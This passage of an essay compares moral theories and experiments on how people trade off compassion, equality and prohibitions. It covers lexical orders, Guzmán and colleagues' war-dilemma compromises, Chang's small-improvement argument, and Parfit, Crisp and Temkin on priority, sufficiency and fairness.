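In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) ranked principles in what he called a lexical order, in which a lower principle decides only between arrangements that satisfy the higher ones. A society must first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then fair equality of opportunity, and only after that may it arrange economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off. So a government may not give poor citizens fewer political rights in return for higher incomes, even if the money would relieve hardship. Rawls applied this ranking only to societies rich enough to secure the liberties, and accepted that a strict order is at best an approximation.

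One possible strict order for the cold-water choice is to pick the option whose heaviest individual burden is lower, and to compare totals only when the heaviest burdens are equal. Suppose either one person must endure 60 seconds or each of n people must endure 59. Under this order, the group suffers however large it is.

Now suppose that someone uses a weight instead. They score each option as w times the heaviest burden plus the total, and pick the option with the lower score. The single person's option scores 60w + 60, and the group's option scores 59w + 59n. The group's option is therefore better only when

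w > 59n − 60

The weight w must be above 176 for a group of four and above 5,840 for a group of 100. No finite w reproduces the strict order, because a large enough group always reverses the choice. Maximin doesn't reproduce it either, because it doesn't use totals to break ties when the heaviest burdens are equal.

However, a large weight can produce the same choices as a strict order when the range of options is limited. If the group in this example never has more than four members, someone with a w of 200 will make the same choices as someone who follows the strict order. An experimenter who sees only those choices can't tell the two apart.

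A threshold can also work as a veto. Someone might reject any option that gives one person more than 100 seconds, and choose the lowest total among the options that remain. This table compares the three rules, using a w of 1 for the weighted sum:

| Options | Weighted sum | Strict order | Veto above 100 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 seconds for one person, or 30 each for 4 | Group suffers | Group suffers | One person suffers |
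| 120 seconds for one person, or 59 each for 100 | One person suffers | Group suffers | Group suffers |
| 60 seconds for one person, or 59 each for 100 | One person suffers | Group suffers | One person suffers |

The veto has no effect below 100 seconds, and above that nothing can outweigh it. The harm threshold in the model that Zoh and colleagues fitted is not a veto, because a large enough total can still outweigh any amount over the threshold.

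Some philosophers defend prohibitions that can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. They may think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but not to save a million. If only one person ever has to die, this view leads to the same choices as giving a heavy weight to not killing. The two views might differ when the number of victims changes. Someone who weighs each victim as heavily as 1,000 people saved would need to save 2,000 to justify killing two, while a threshold could stay at 1,000 or rise by a different amount.

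### A war with room for compromise

The trolley stories can't show whether people are able to trade a prohibition for lives saved, because they offer only two extreme options. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die and almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also bomb less, and every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. The version that Guzmán and colleagues showed to participants had five options:

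| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 |

Someone who treats "do not kill civilians" as an absolute demand should choose the first row, and someone who wants the fewest deaths should choose the last. The other three rows are compromise judgments, which partly satisfy each value. They make little sense to someone who can only obey the prohibition or override it, because they break it without saving as many lives as possible.

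In an online survey of 1,745 American adults, Guzmán and colleagues presented 21 scenarios of this kind, with between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk. Each civilian death would save between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extreme options, and 15 also offered something in between. Every participant went through all 21 scenarios twice. In one round, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

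Seventy-one per cent of participants made a compromise judgment in at least one round. These judgments were too frequent to be occasional slips. Within any round, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so at least three times, and overall they chose a compromise 58 per cent of the time when one was available.

Guzmán and colleagues explain such choices with a "rightness function", a formula that gives every possible outcome a score for how right it feels. They suggest that people unconsciously form one for the situation at hand and choose the available option with the highest score. The function that best fitted participants' average answers was close to

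rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 when neither side was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With α at 0.61 and lives in millions, sparing every civilian in the example scores 1.56 and saving every soldier scores 1.53. The middle option, which spares 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, scores 2.19.

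The square roots make each additional million lives count for less than the one before. Without them, the same person would add 0.61 points per million civilians and 0.39 per million soldiers, and would rank sparing every civilian best. A plain weighted sum of lives almost always favours one end of the menu, so frequent compromises are evidence against both that kind of sum and absolute demands.

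### Were the compromises consistent?

A person might choose a compromise at random or to avoid a difficult question. To find out, Guzmán and colleagues used a test from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. The test checks whether someone's choices could all have come from a single ranking of outcomes, assuming that saving more people is always better.

A participant can fail the test with only two choices. Suppose that in the example above, where each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers, a participant chooses to kill all 4 million civilians to save all 6 million soldiers. In another scenario, each civilian killed saves 3.5 soldiers, and the participant can kill up to 2 million civilians to save up to 7 million soldiers. This time, the participant spares all 2 million civilians and saves no soldiers.

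In the first scenario, the participant chose to save 6 million soldiers rather than spare 2 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers. They must therefore also prefer saving 6 million soldiers to sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. But in the second scenario they chose to spare the 2 million civilians and save no soldiers, although they could have saved 7 million soldiers, which is better than saving 6 million. The choices contradict each other, since the participant killed civilians to save an additional 3 million soldiers but refused to do so to save an additional 7 million.

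A participant could commit up to 152 violations across the 21 scenarios, and simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. Between 71 and 78 per cent of real participants had none, depending on the version. Some of them had none automatically, because anyone who always spares every civilian or always saves every soldier is consistent. The people who compromised are therefore a better test, and 58 to 64 per cent of them had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who intended only extreme answers and compromised by mistake. In the version with unwilling civilians and soldiers, 62 per cent of these simulated people had seven violations or fewer, compared with 92 per cent of the real participants who compromised.

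### The exchange with Greene

In a letter to the journal, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can …* (2023), Greene objected that the dual-process theory leaves room for compromise judgments. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that this misses their central point. They argue that the theory might allow for compromises, but that no version of it explains why the compromises are consistent with one another. Greene had cited a 2014 paper on how people integrate emotional reactions with estimates of overall benefit. Cosmides and colleagues reply that this paper addresses only how acceptable extreme options are and has no mechanism for picking the best point in between.

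Cosmides and colleagues are right about the original theory. If alarms were non-negotiable, most people would not compromise. Greene can keep the theory by allowing that people weigh the alarm against other reasons, but then it no longer supports the view that moral demands can't be traded.

Their claim that no version could explain the results is too strong. Someone who feels torn between two demands might go halfway each time, sparing half the civilians and half the soldiers. Apart from the effects of rounding, that person would pass the GARP test, because going halfway always maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. They wouldn't need to calculate anything unconsciously or keep track of earlier answers. Not everyone can have done this, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian killed saved more of them.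 But we can't tell from consistent compromises alone how a person reached them.

The war dilemma may also be a weak trigger for the alarm. Greene's theory was originally about personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge. Guzmán and colleagues argue that bombing should set off the alarm too, because it is avoidable and uses the deaths of others as a means. Their participants, however, were choosing millions of deaths from a menu on behalf of an imaginary country. Most people will trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives in such a setting, but the results do not show that they would treat pushing a stranger to their death as one consideration among others.

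### Taking from an orphan, and being torn

Perera, Canic and Ludvig (2015) used small sums of money to test whether people would harm one identifiable person to benefit others. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary of the experiment, *Cruel to be kind but not cruel for cash*, nearly 700 people online saw a photo of an orphan and divided 100 cents. Some divided the money between the orphan and themselves, and others between the orphan and a charity that could help more orphans with the same amount. The money either belonged to nobody at first or already belonged to the orphan, in which case participants had to take it from the orphan to keep it or give it to the charity.

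Participants left the orphan less when the rest went to the charity than when they could keep it, but they left more when the money was already the orphan's. Reluctance to take from the orphan reduced how much they took but did not generally stop them, which is more consistent with weighing the harm against other aims than with treating it as forbidden. They spent about ten seconds longer on the decision when the charity was involved, and longest when they had to take money from the orphan to give to the charity. Still, a minority may have refused to take anything without this showing in the averages, and stakes of a few cents are a poor test of whether people treat a moral demand as absolute.

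People who feel bound by two demands may be unable to choose. Most experiments force them to answer, which makes reluctant choices look the same as confident ones. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, let participants skip a dilemma. They analysed data from 787 people who judged 12 scenarios in each of two sessions a week apart. In every scenario, an action would kill one person and either save five others or bring some trivial benefit.

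Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer call their model the CNIS Conflict model, after consequences, norms, inaction and skipping. In the dilemmas where a norm against killing conflicts with saving five people, a participant notices the conflict with some probability. They then either resolve it or skip. If they resolve it, the probability that they side with the better outcome is

C / (C + N)

where C is the strength of their tendency to judge by consequences and N is the strength of their tendency to judge by norms. Suppose that someone notices the conflict 60 per cent of the time, resolves 90 per cent of the conflicts they notice, and has a C of 0.3 and an N of 0.6. Over all such dilemmas, they will notice the conflict and follow the norm 36 per cent of the time, notice it and accept the killing 18 per cent of the time, and skip because they are torn 6 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent,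 they do not notice a conflict, and answer from one tendency alone or guess.

This is a middle position between treating moral demands as commands and treating them as weights. The strengths of the two tendencies affect how often a person follows each one, but on any single occasion the person follows only one of them or gives no answer. The model fitted the data better than versions without conflict, partly because participants skipped more often when the norm conflicted with the better outcome. However, the scenarios offered no compromises, so it is unclear whether torn participants would have chosen one.

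Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also asked participants to judge imaginary people who had answered the same dilemmas and criticised each other's answers. Fifty-four per cent consistently sided with someone who rejected all sacrifices, whether the death was a means of saving the five or only a side effect. Yet this distinction did affect the same participants' own answers to the dilemmas. People who endorse a flat prohibition may therefore apply it less strictly than they say. The benefit was also never more than five lives, so even someone who rejected every sacrifice might have accepted one to save 5,000.

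### Extreme cases

The no-trade view therefore describes most people's judgments poorly, at least when the options are moderate and compromise is possible. It may still be right about some people. In the war experiment, 367 of the 1,745 participants gave the same extreme answer in every scenario of both rounds. Those who always chose the fewest deaths may simply have counted all lives equally, since each civilian killed saved more than one soldier. Those who always spared the civilians may have been following an absolute demand, or they may have thought a civilian's life worth more than seven soldiers' lives, since no scenario saved more than seven soldiers per civilian killed.

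The view may also be right about most people when the stakes are extreme. The typical participant in the cold-water experiment had a δ of 0.95 and a threshold of about 10 seconds. If those values held for much longer times, the participant would lean towards leaving one person in painfully cold water for an hour to spare 7,200 others ten seconds each. Few people would probably agree to that, but the experiment gives no evidence either way. If they refused, a researcher could add a veto on any burden long enough to cause lasting injury. The veto wouldn't change the predictions for shorter times, so data from mild burdens alone can't show whether people have one.

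## The view that weights depend on the case and some values share no scale

People who give compassion and equality personal weights bring a fixed policy to the cold-water choice, and so do people who refuse to trade one of the values at all. Several philosophers doubt that anyone has such a policy, or should have one. Some argue that how much a value matters depends on the case. Others argue that some values have no common scale, so no weight can convert an amount of one into an amount of the other. A person can accept either idea without the other. For example, a parent might care a great deal about equality when dividing chores and very little when one child is ill, yet know exactly how much it counts each time.

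### Duties that only judgment can rank

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident instead. Ross argues that the person should help because the duty to relieve distress is stronger in these circumstances than the duty to keep promises, not simply because helping does more good.

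Ross calls an act a prima facie duty if some feature of it, such as keeping a promise, would make it a duty if it had no other morally significant feature. Ross lists keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. Compassion falls under helping and not injuring. Equality is not on the list, because by justice Ross means giving people happiness in proportion to their merit. Someone who values equality would have to add it, and Ross says the list may be incomplete.

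Ross argues that the amount of good is not all that counts. He imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He thinks it would be wrong to break the promise for so small a gain, but that a much larger gain might justify it. This example is consistent with personal weights, because a person who always counted a broken promise as a loss of 50 units would agree with Ross about both gains.

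The disagreement is over whether any such number exists. Ross holds that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This resembles a weighted sum, but he sees no general rule for how much each duty counts. The duties to keep promises and not to injure people are usually stricter than the duty to help. Otherwise, people must study the situation and form an opinion, much as they judge a poem's overall beauty without adding up its merits and defects. Ross admits that such judgments are highly fallible.

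Critics object that Ross's view leaves people with no principle for deciding what to do. Ross replies that anyone who wants to produce the most good has the same problem if there is more than one kind of good. Someone choosing between giving people knowledge and giving them pleasure can only form an opinion about which is worth more. This is a fair reply to rival philosophers, but a psychologist who wants to predict that opinion still needs to know what it depends on.

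### What remains after the choice

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued that conflicts between values are permanent. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent" and adds that any choice between them may bring an irreparable loss. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996), he names equality and mercy among the ultimate values that no world could fully combine. In a late text reprinted by The Great Ideas (2022), he also describes justice as not fully compatible with mercy.

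If Berlin is right, no policy will end the conflict between compassion and equality, but that does not show that the two lack a common scale. Two values can be impossible to realise together and still easy to measure against each other. A shopper with ten pounds cannot spend all of it on bread and all of it on milk, but can still compare the two by price.

In *Problems of the Self*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of factual belief. When someone discovers that two of their factual beliefs conflict, at least one tends to weaken, and deciding that it is false gets rid of it. But a person who can satisfy only one of two desires may go on regretting the other. In Greek myth, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that his expedition can go ahead. Even if he lies awake at night convinced that he did the better thing, Williams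 thinks it would be glib to call him irrational, because he is not lying awake out of doubt about his choice.

Someone could reply that such regret is only natural distress at having caused pain and has no bearing on what the person ought to have done. Williams answers with the case of someone who breaks a promise for good reasons and regrets it. A person would feel that regret only if they thought promises mattered. Fives (2024) objects that Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated.

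Regret is weak evidence about whether compassion and equality share a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that someone may prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still feel that they have missed something, because vanilla cannot replace chocolate. But a person who decides by a weighted sum of the two values can also feel regret. A participant who spares the single person in the cold-water experiment still counts the group's extra 60 seconds of pain as bad, and could reasonably want to make it up to them. Regret does count against the idea that the outweighed value stops mattering once the choice is made.

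### Features that change sides

Ross thought that a duty can vary in strength but always counts in the same direction, so having made a promise is always a reason to keep it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, disagrees. In *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. Particularists call this the holism of reasons.

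Dancy thinks that moral reasons, like reasons for belief, can change with the case. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. Similarly, wiping a sweating man's brow is considerate, and that is usually a reason to do it. But if he is sweating because he is torturing someone, the fact that it is considerate is no reason to do it.

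If that is right, compassion has no constant weight, not even a small one, because relieving discomfort sometimes counts for nothing. The same may be true of equality. When a thief and his victim end up with equal shares of the stolen money, few people would count the equality in the outcome's favour.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, can reply by building the exception into the principle. They might hold that relieving discomfort always counts in favour of an act unless it helps someone do wrong. Dancy responds that this confuses a reason with a condition that lets it operate. In his view, the man's discomfort is the reason to help him, and the fact that he isn't torturing anyone only allows his discomfort to count as a reason.

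This distinction matters to philosophers, but it makes little difference to a model of choice. Either way, the model needs a term that multiplies the weight on relieving pain by a number that depends on what the sufferer is doing. The best model in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* already has terms of this kind, since its weight on inequality shrinks as helping becomes more expensive. An endless list of exceptions would weaken the weighing account, because each new case would need a new term and the old terms would predict nothing.

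In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, Garrett Cullity defends a weak form of particularism as a middle position. On this view, some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. The pain of an innocent person, which is at stake in the cold-water experiment, is a good candidate for the second kind. The example of the torturer's brow is therefore a poor reason to expect compassion to stop counting in that experiment.

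### The small-improvement argument

A value could count in the same direction in every case and still share no scale with another value. The main argument for this is the small-improvement argument. Versions of it date to the 1950s, and the philosopher Ruth Chang sets it out step by step in *Hard Choices* (2017).

Here is how it might apply to compassion, in the sense of minimising total suffering, and equality. Suppose that a health service has a fixed number of nurses to treat a painful illness. A hundred patients live in the city and a hundred in the countryside, and without treatment each of them is in pain for six hours a day. The service can choose between these policies:

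- **C, the compassionate policy.** All the nurses work in the city, where they waste no time travelling. City patients are in pain for two hours a day and country patients for six, so the total is 800 hours.
- **E, the equal policy.** The nurses divide their time so that everybody is in pain for five hours a day. The total is 1,000 hours.
- **C+, an improved version of C.** This is the same as C, but a telephone service also spares each country patient six minutes of pain a day. The total is 790 hours, and the gap between city and country patients is slightly smaller than under C.

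The argument then runs as follows:

1. C is neither better nor worse than E.
2. C+ is better than C.
3. C+ is not better than E.
4. If C and E were equally good, anything better than C would also be better than E. C+ would then be better than E, which contradicts step 3. So C and E are not equally good.
5. Therefore C is not better than E, not worse than E, and not equally good.

Step 2 is hard to deny, since C+ has less pain and less inequality than C. Many people might feel the way steps 1 and 3 describe. They can't decide between the policies, and six minutes of pain relief for the country patients doesn't change that.

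Someone who believes in a common scale must reject step 1 or step 3. To see why, suppose that a person scores each policy by adding the total hours of pain to w times the gap in hours between a city patient and a country patient. Lower scores are better. The weight w determines which step the person rejects:

| w | Score of C | Score of C+ | Score of E | Steps the person rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
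| 40 | 960 | 946 | 1,000 | 1 and 3 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 985 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 52 | 1,008 | 992.8 | 1,000 | 1 and 3 |
| 60 | 1,040 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1 |

Step 1 is true only when w is exactly 50, and step 3 is false at that value. So if someone accepts both steps, and is right to, no single weight describes their values.

Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggest that people make judgments with this structure. The experiments don't show whether those judgments are correct.

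### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

A defender of the common scale can say that one policy is better and we don't know which. If the person's true weight is 60, for example, E is better than both versions of C, and step 1 seems plausible only because the person doesn't know their own weight precisely.

Chang answers with choices in which the chooser's own judgment settles the comparison. For example, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than before, but still not tastier than the sorbet. The question is only how the desserts taste to this person, so there is no hidden fact for them to discover.

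In another of Chang's examples, which is closer to compassion, a patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient might reasonably judge that neither is more painful, but that they are not equally painful either. If so, even total suffering cannot be measured on a single scale. The cold-water experiment avoids this problem by using one kind of pain and varying only how long it lasts.

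The nurses, however, don't have this kind of authority. Someone choosing a policy for 200 strangers could easily be mistaken about how bad the strangers' pain is or how much equality matters. Chang replies that people need only be certain enough to act, just as someone can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. But people need more certainty when more is at stake, so the appeal to ignorance is harder to dismiss for choices about other people's suffering than for choices between desserts.

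Another reply is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". John Broome is its most influential defender. It holds that C is better than E, worse than E or equally good, but that it is indeterminate which. In the example, w might lie between 45 and 60 with no fact about where in that range. C+ is better than C at every weight in the range. But E is worse than both at 45 and better than both at 60, so it is indeterminate how E compares with either. This matches what people feel about the three policies without abandoning the scale. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument can't distinguish vagueness from a real failure of comparison.

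Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which option is better, people could settle a hard choice arbitrarily, but flipping a coin to choose a career seems wrong. The objection has some force for careers but less for public policy, where an official who finds two policies this close might think a coin toss is the fairest way to decide which patients get the nurses. The dispute matters less than it seems for predicting what people will choose, because on both views a range of weights describes a person better than a single number does.

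Chang's own proposal is that C and E may be "on a par". Values that no common unit can measure may still be comparable. Nobody needs a unit to see that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie. Chang thinks that besides better, worse and equal there is a fourth way to compare, which applies when two options are in the same neighbourhood of value but differ greatly in kind. Under parity the difference between the options is not zero, as it would be if they were equal, but it favours neither. (Some philosophers use "incommensurable" for any pair that is neither better, worse nor equal. Here it means only that no common scale can measure the values.)

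Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that such options are comparable. She starts with a much worse version of C, in which the nurses spare city patients one minute of pain and country patients none. This version is clearly worse than E, so the two are comparable. She then improves it a minute at a time until it becomes C. If no single minute can make two comparable policies incomparable, C and E must be comparable too. But the same style of reasoning seems to prove that removing grains of sand one at a time never destroys a heap, and small steps can add up to a change even when nobody can point to the step that made it.

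### Choosing without a ranking

People do make choices like this, and economists usually infer a ranking from choices. In the war experiment by Guzmán and colleagues, most people's choices were consistent enough to have come from a ranking. This suggests that people have a common scale for these values, even if they can't describe it.

But a choice does not require a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values discusses the economist Amartya Sen's standard that people may choose any option that is not worse than another. The health service could then justify either C or E.

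Chang rejects this for options that can't be compared at all, and offers a different answer for options on a par. When the reasons that the situation supplies favour neither option, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. If someone commits to treating city and country patients alike, E becomes the better choice for that person. Others will drift, choosing whatever is easiest without standing behind it. For people who commit, the ranking results from the choice. Even consistent behaviour may be poor evidence that a ranking already existed, since a participant in the war experiment could have settled on a policy in the first few scenarios and followed it in the rest.

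One person may commit to equality and another to compassion because each already leaned that way. A researcher could then measure the leaning beforehand and call it a weight. Chang can reply that a leaning may explain a commitment without being a reason for it. This reply protects the philosophical claim, but a psychologist who explains choices by weights needs only a leaning that predicts them. Chang's proposal is a real alternative to personal weights only if nothing measurable in advance predicts which way people will commit.

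Choosing without a ranking can also leave people worse off. Suppose the health service starts with C+, switches to E, which is not worse, and a year later switches to C, which is not worse than E. Each step seems permissible, but the service ends up with a worse policy than it started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that whoever chooses E over C+ has also chosen E over anything worse than C+, and should keep E unless they disown the earlier decision. On Chang's view, the commitment to E gives the service a reason to keep it.

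### How the relationship sets the rule

If people set new weights in every case, the view may seem to predict nothing, because a researcher could explain any choice by saying that the circumstances called for it.

Ross and Dancy both leave some room for prediction. Ross treats duties as general and leaves only their ranking to judgment. Dancy accepts that people can learn from earlier cases, but only that a feature that mattered before may well matter again. So we might predict that people will rarely ignore a stranger's pain, but not how many seconds of it they will accept for the sake of equality.

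To predict more, we need to know which circumstances change the weights. Ross suggests that our relationship to the people affected is one of them. He criticises the idea that other people matter only as possible beneficiaries, since they may also be our creditors, children, friends or fellow citizens, and each relationship brings its own duty.

The psychologists Tage Rai and Alan Fiske developed a similar idea into a theory of moral judgment in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (2011). They argue that people judge an act by what the relationship between the parties requires, and describe four models of relationships. Under unity, people treat the group as one body and help whoever is in need. Under hierarchy, higher-ranked people are entitled to more but must protect those below them. Under equality, everyone gets the same share, takes equal turns and returns favours in kind.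 Under proportionality, people receive benefits in line with what they contributed or deserve.

Suppose several people have ten litres of drinking water to divide. A family might give most of it to a child with a fever. Flatmates might split it evenly, soldiers might serve the officers first, and business partners might divide it according to what each paid. The same person could belong to all four groups and think each division right, without any change in their compassion or their sense of equality.

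According to the theory, the conflict between compassion and equality is partly about what kind of relationship people are in. Five siblings who had to divide the cold-water pain might try to spare the frailest, while five colleagues on a rota might insist on equal turns. Most of the experiments described so far involved anonymous strangers, so participants had little information about the relationship and may have imagined different ones. Those differences could explain some of the apparent variation in personal weights.

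The theory risks circularity, because a researcher who sees an even split can always say that the parties had a relationship of equality. To avoid this, researchers must assign the relationship themselves or ask about it before anyone chooses. Even then, people in different cultures may apply different models to the same relationship, such as marriage, and one relationship can involve several models at once. The theory also describes what people believe is right, whereas Ross was trying to say what is right. People can be mistaken about this, as soldiers may be when they agree that officers should drink first.

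### Where the predictions differ

The small-improvement argument leads to a test. Suppose someone sees the nursing policies many times, chooses C over E half the time, and chooses C+ over C 95 per cent of the time. On the weighing account with the logit rule, C and E must have the same sum, so C+ is ahead of both by the same amount. The person should therefore also choose C+ over E 95 per cent of the time. If C and E are on a par, the person could still choose C+ over E only about half the time.

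A result of 60 per cent wouldn't settle the matter, because people probably make fewer mistakes when they compare similar policies than when they compare very different ones. The weighing account can allow for this with a lower consistency, c, for the harder comparison, but it still predicts that the percentage will rise with every further improvement to C, however slowly. Parity predicts a stretch in which improvements make no difference, then a rise once C is clearly better. Researchers would need many choices from each person to tell a flat stretch from a shallow slope.

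If weights depend on the case, they should change when the relationship or the history changes, even if all the amounts stay the same. Some evidence already supports this. In the war experiment, the average weight on civilians depended on whether the civilians supported the war and whether the soldiers had volunteered. People's attitude to reversing the ranks of two strangers may also depend on whether luck or a selfish choice made the strangers unequal.

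Someone who believes in personal weights can account for these shifts by adding terms for consent and blame. The two views make different predictions about whether people keep the same ranking relative to one another. If weights are personal, the people who care most about equality in one setting should still rank near the top in another, even if everyone's weight has fallen. If the case determines the weights, the ranking may change completely, and a weight measured among strangers may poorly predict what the same person does among colleagues. Experiments that test the same people at different times and in different settings can therefore provide evidence against one view or the other.

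Chang's idea of commitment predicts that a choice between options on a par will affect later choices. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to an opening pair of policies that makes either equality or compassion slightly easier to choose, then give everyone the same series of hard choices. If people have stable personal weights, the opening pair should not affect their later choices. If it does, commitment is one explanation, but so are habit and the wish to appear consistent. To support Chang's version, the effect would have to be stronger in people who committed to their first choice than in people who made it without committing.

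## The view that compassion and equality are one concern

The accounts so far treat compassion and equality as two values that can conflict. But someone who picks the more equal option in the cold-water choice may not care about equality at all, since that option also relieves the person who faces the most pain. Some philosophers think that much of what looks like concern for equality is really concern for people who are badly off. Some psychologists go further and claim that all moral judgments, including those about fairness, are judgments about harm.

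### Priority without equality

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) puts the healthy child's welfare at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off, and he calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

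Parfit points out that this urgency could come from narrowing the gap between the children, which moving to the city reduces from 16 to 10, or from helping a child who is badly off. We can separate the two by asking whether helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling. Parfit suspects that Nagel would say yes, in which case the gap is irrelevant.

On the priority view, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, whatever others have. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would struggle to breathe even if nobody were lower down. He measures benefits in units of welfare, and on this view even equal gains in welfare matter more when they go to the worse off. This goes beyond the familiar point that a hundred pounds does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

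The main argument for preferring priority to equality is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in one respect, however it comes about. Suppose half of a population is blind and a disaster blinds the other half. Egalitarians can say the disaster made things much worse overall, because they value welfare as well as equality. But they must also say it made things better in one respect, although it helped nobody. Many people find that absurd, and the priority view does not imply it.

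Parfit (2012) argues that a theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. He therefore rejects the reply from some egalitarians that only a theory's overall verdicts matter and that their own theories give sensible ones.

Others hold that inequality is bad only when somebody has acted unjustly. They escape the objection, but they can't object to the inequality in a case Parfit calls the Divided World. Half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither half knows the other exists. Either one half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone is at 140. Anyone who prefers the second world, despite its lower average, can't appeal to envy, conflict or injustice, because the two halves have no contact. They must think either that the gap is bad in itself or that gains to the people at 100 matter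 more than gains to the people at 200.

### Having enough

In an influential 1987 article, Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no importance in itself and that what matters is that everyone has enough. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replied that this attacks a straw man, since few egalitarians think equality of money matters in itself. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, avoided this problem by arguing that people should have enough welfare rather than enough money, and based this view on compassion.

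Crisp mainly objects to the priority view. Suppose that raising someone from welfare level 1 to level 2 counts for 100, raising them from 2 to 3 counts for 99, and so on, down to 3 for raising them from 98 to 99. We can either relieve the pain of ten people at level 1, who would each gain 50 levels, or give a very good chocolate to 15,000 people at level 98, who would each gain one level. The pain relief is worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in total. The chocolates are worth 45,000, so giving them is better on the priority view. Different weights would change only the number of chocolate recipients needed to outweigh the people in pain.

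A prioritarian could make large numbers of well-off people count for less, but Crisp thinks this fails too. In the Beverly Hills case, fine wine can go either to ten rich people, raising them from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising them from 90 to 92. Crisp finds it absurd to insist on giving it to the ten. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour people at 80 over people at 90, because both have enough.

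Crisp therefore asks what an impartial spectator would want after imagining everyone's position and feeling compassion for the badly off. This compassion stops once a person's life is good enough. Below that threshold, benefits matter more when they are larger, go to more people, or go to people who are worse off. Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold take absolute priority over any benefit to people above it. Crisp tentatively suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anybody.

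This has a drawback that Crisp accepts. With a threshold of 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. This is the chocolate problem in reverse, since a small gain to one person now outweighs huge gains to millions.

In a reply to critics, Crisp (2003) stresses that this compassion is a "theorized" version of the ordinary feeling. The spectator gives no special weight to a millionaire with a headache, though a kind person would feel for them. A questionnaire about how readily people feel for others would therefore be a poor measure of whether they accept Crisp's principle.

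### Temkin's defence

Temkin defends equality as a kind of fairness. On this view, it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Crisp speculates that the idea grew out of envy, which people extended through sympathy to the disadvantages of others. Temkin finds this implausible, because people sympathise with a complaint only when they think it reasonable, and they would not sympathise with mere envy.

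Temkin argues that fairness differs from compassion using the example of John, who is miserable either because he ignored his own better judgment or because a branch fell on him during a walk. Temkin feels compassion in both cases but a stronger pull to help when John was merely unlucky. Crisp could reply that undeserved misery calls for more compassion. Temkin thinks this reply only brings fairness into the definition of compassion. He seems right, because John suffers equally in both cases.

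Temkin also imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have wonderful lives. Andrea's is slightly better, and she also finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would hide it under his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Becky has more than enough, so Crisp's principle gives no reason to do this, but the priority view does, because Becky is worse off than Andrea.

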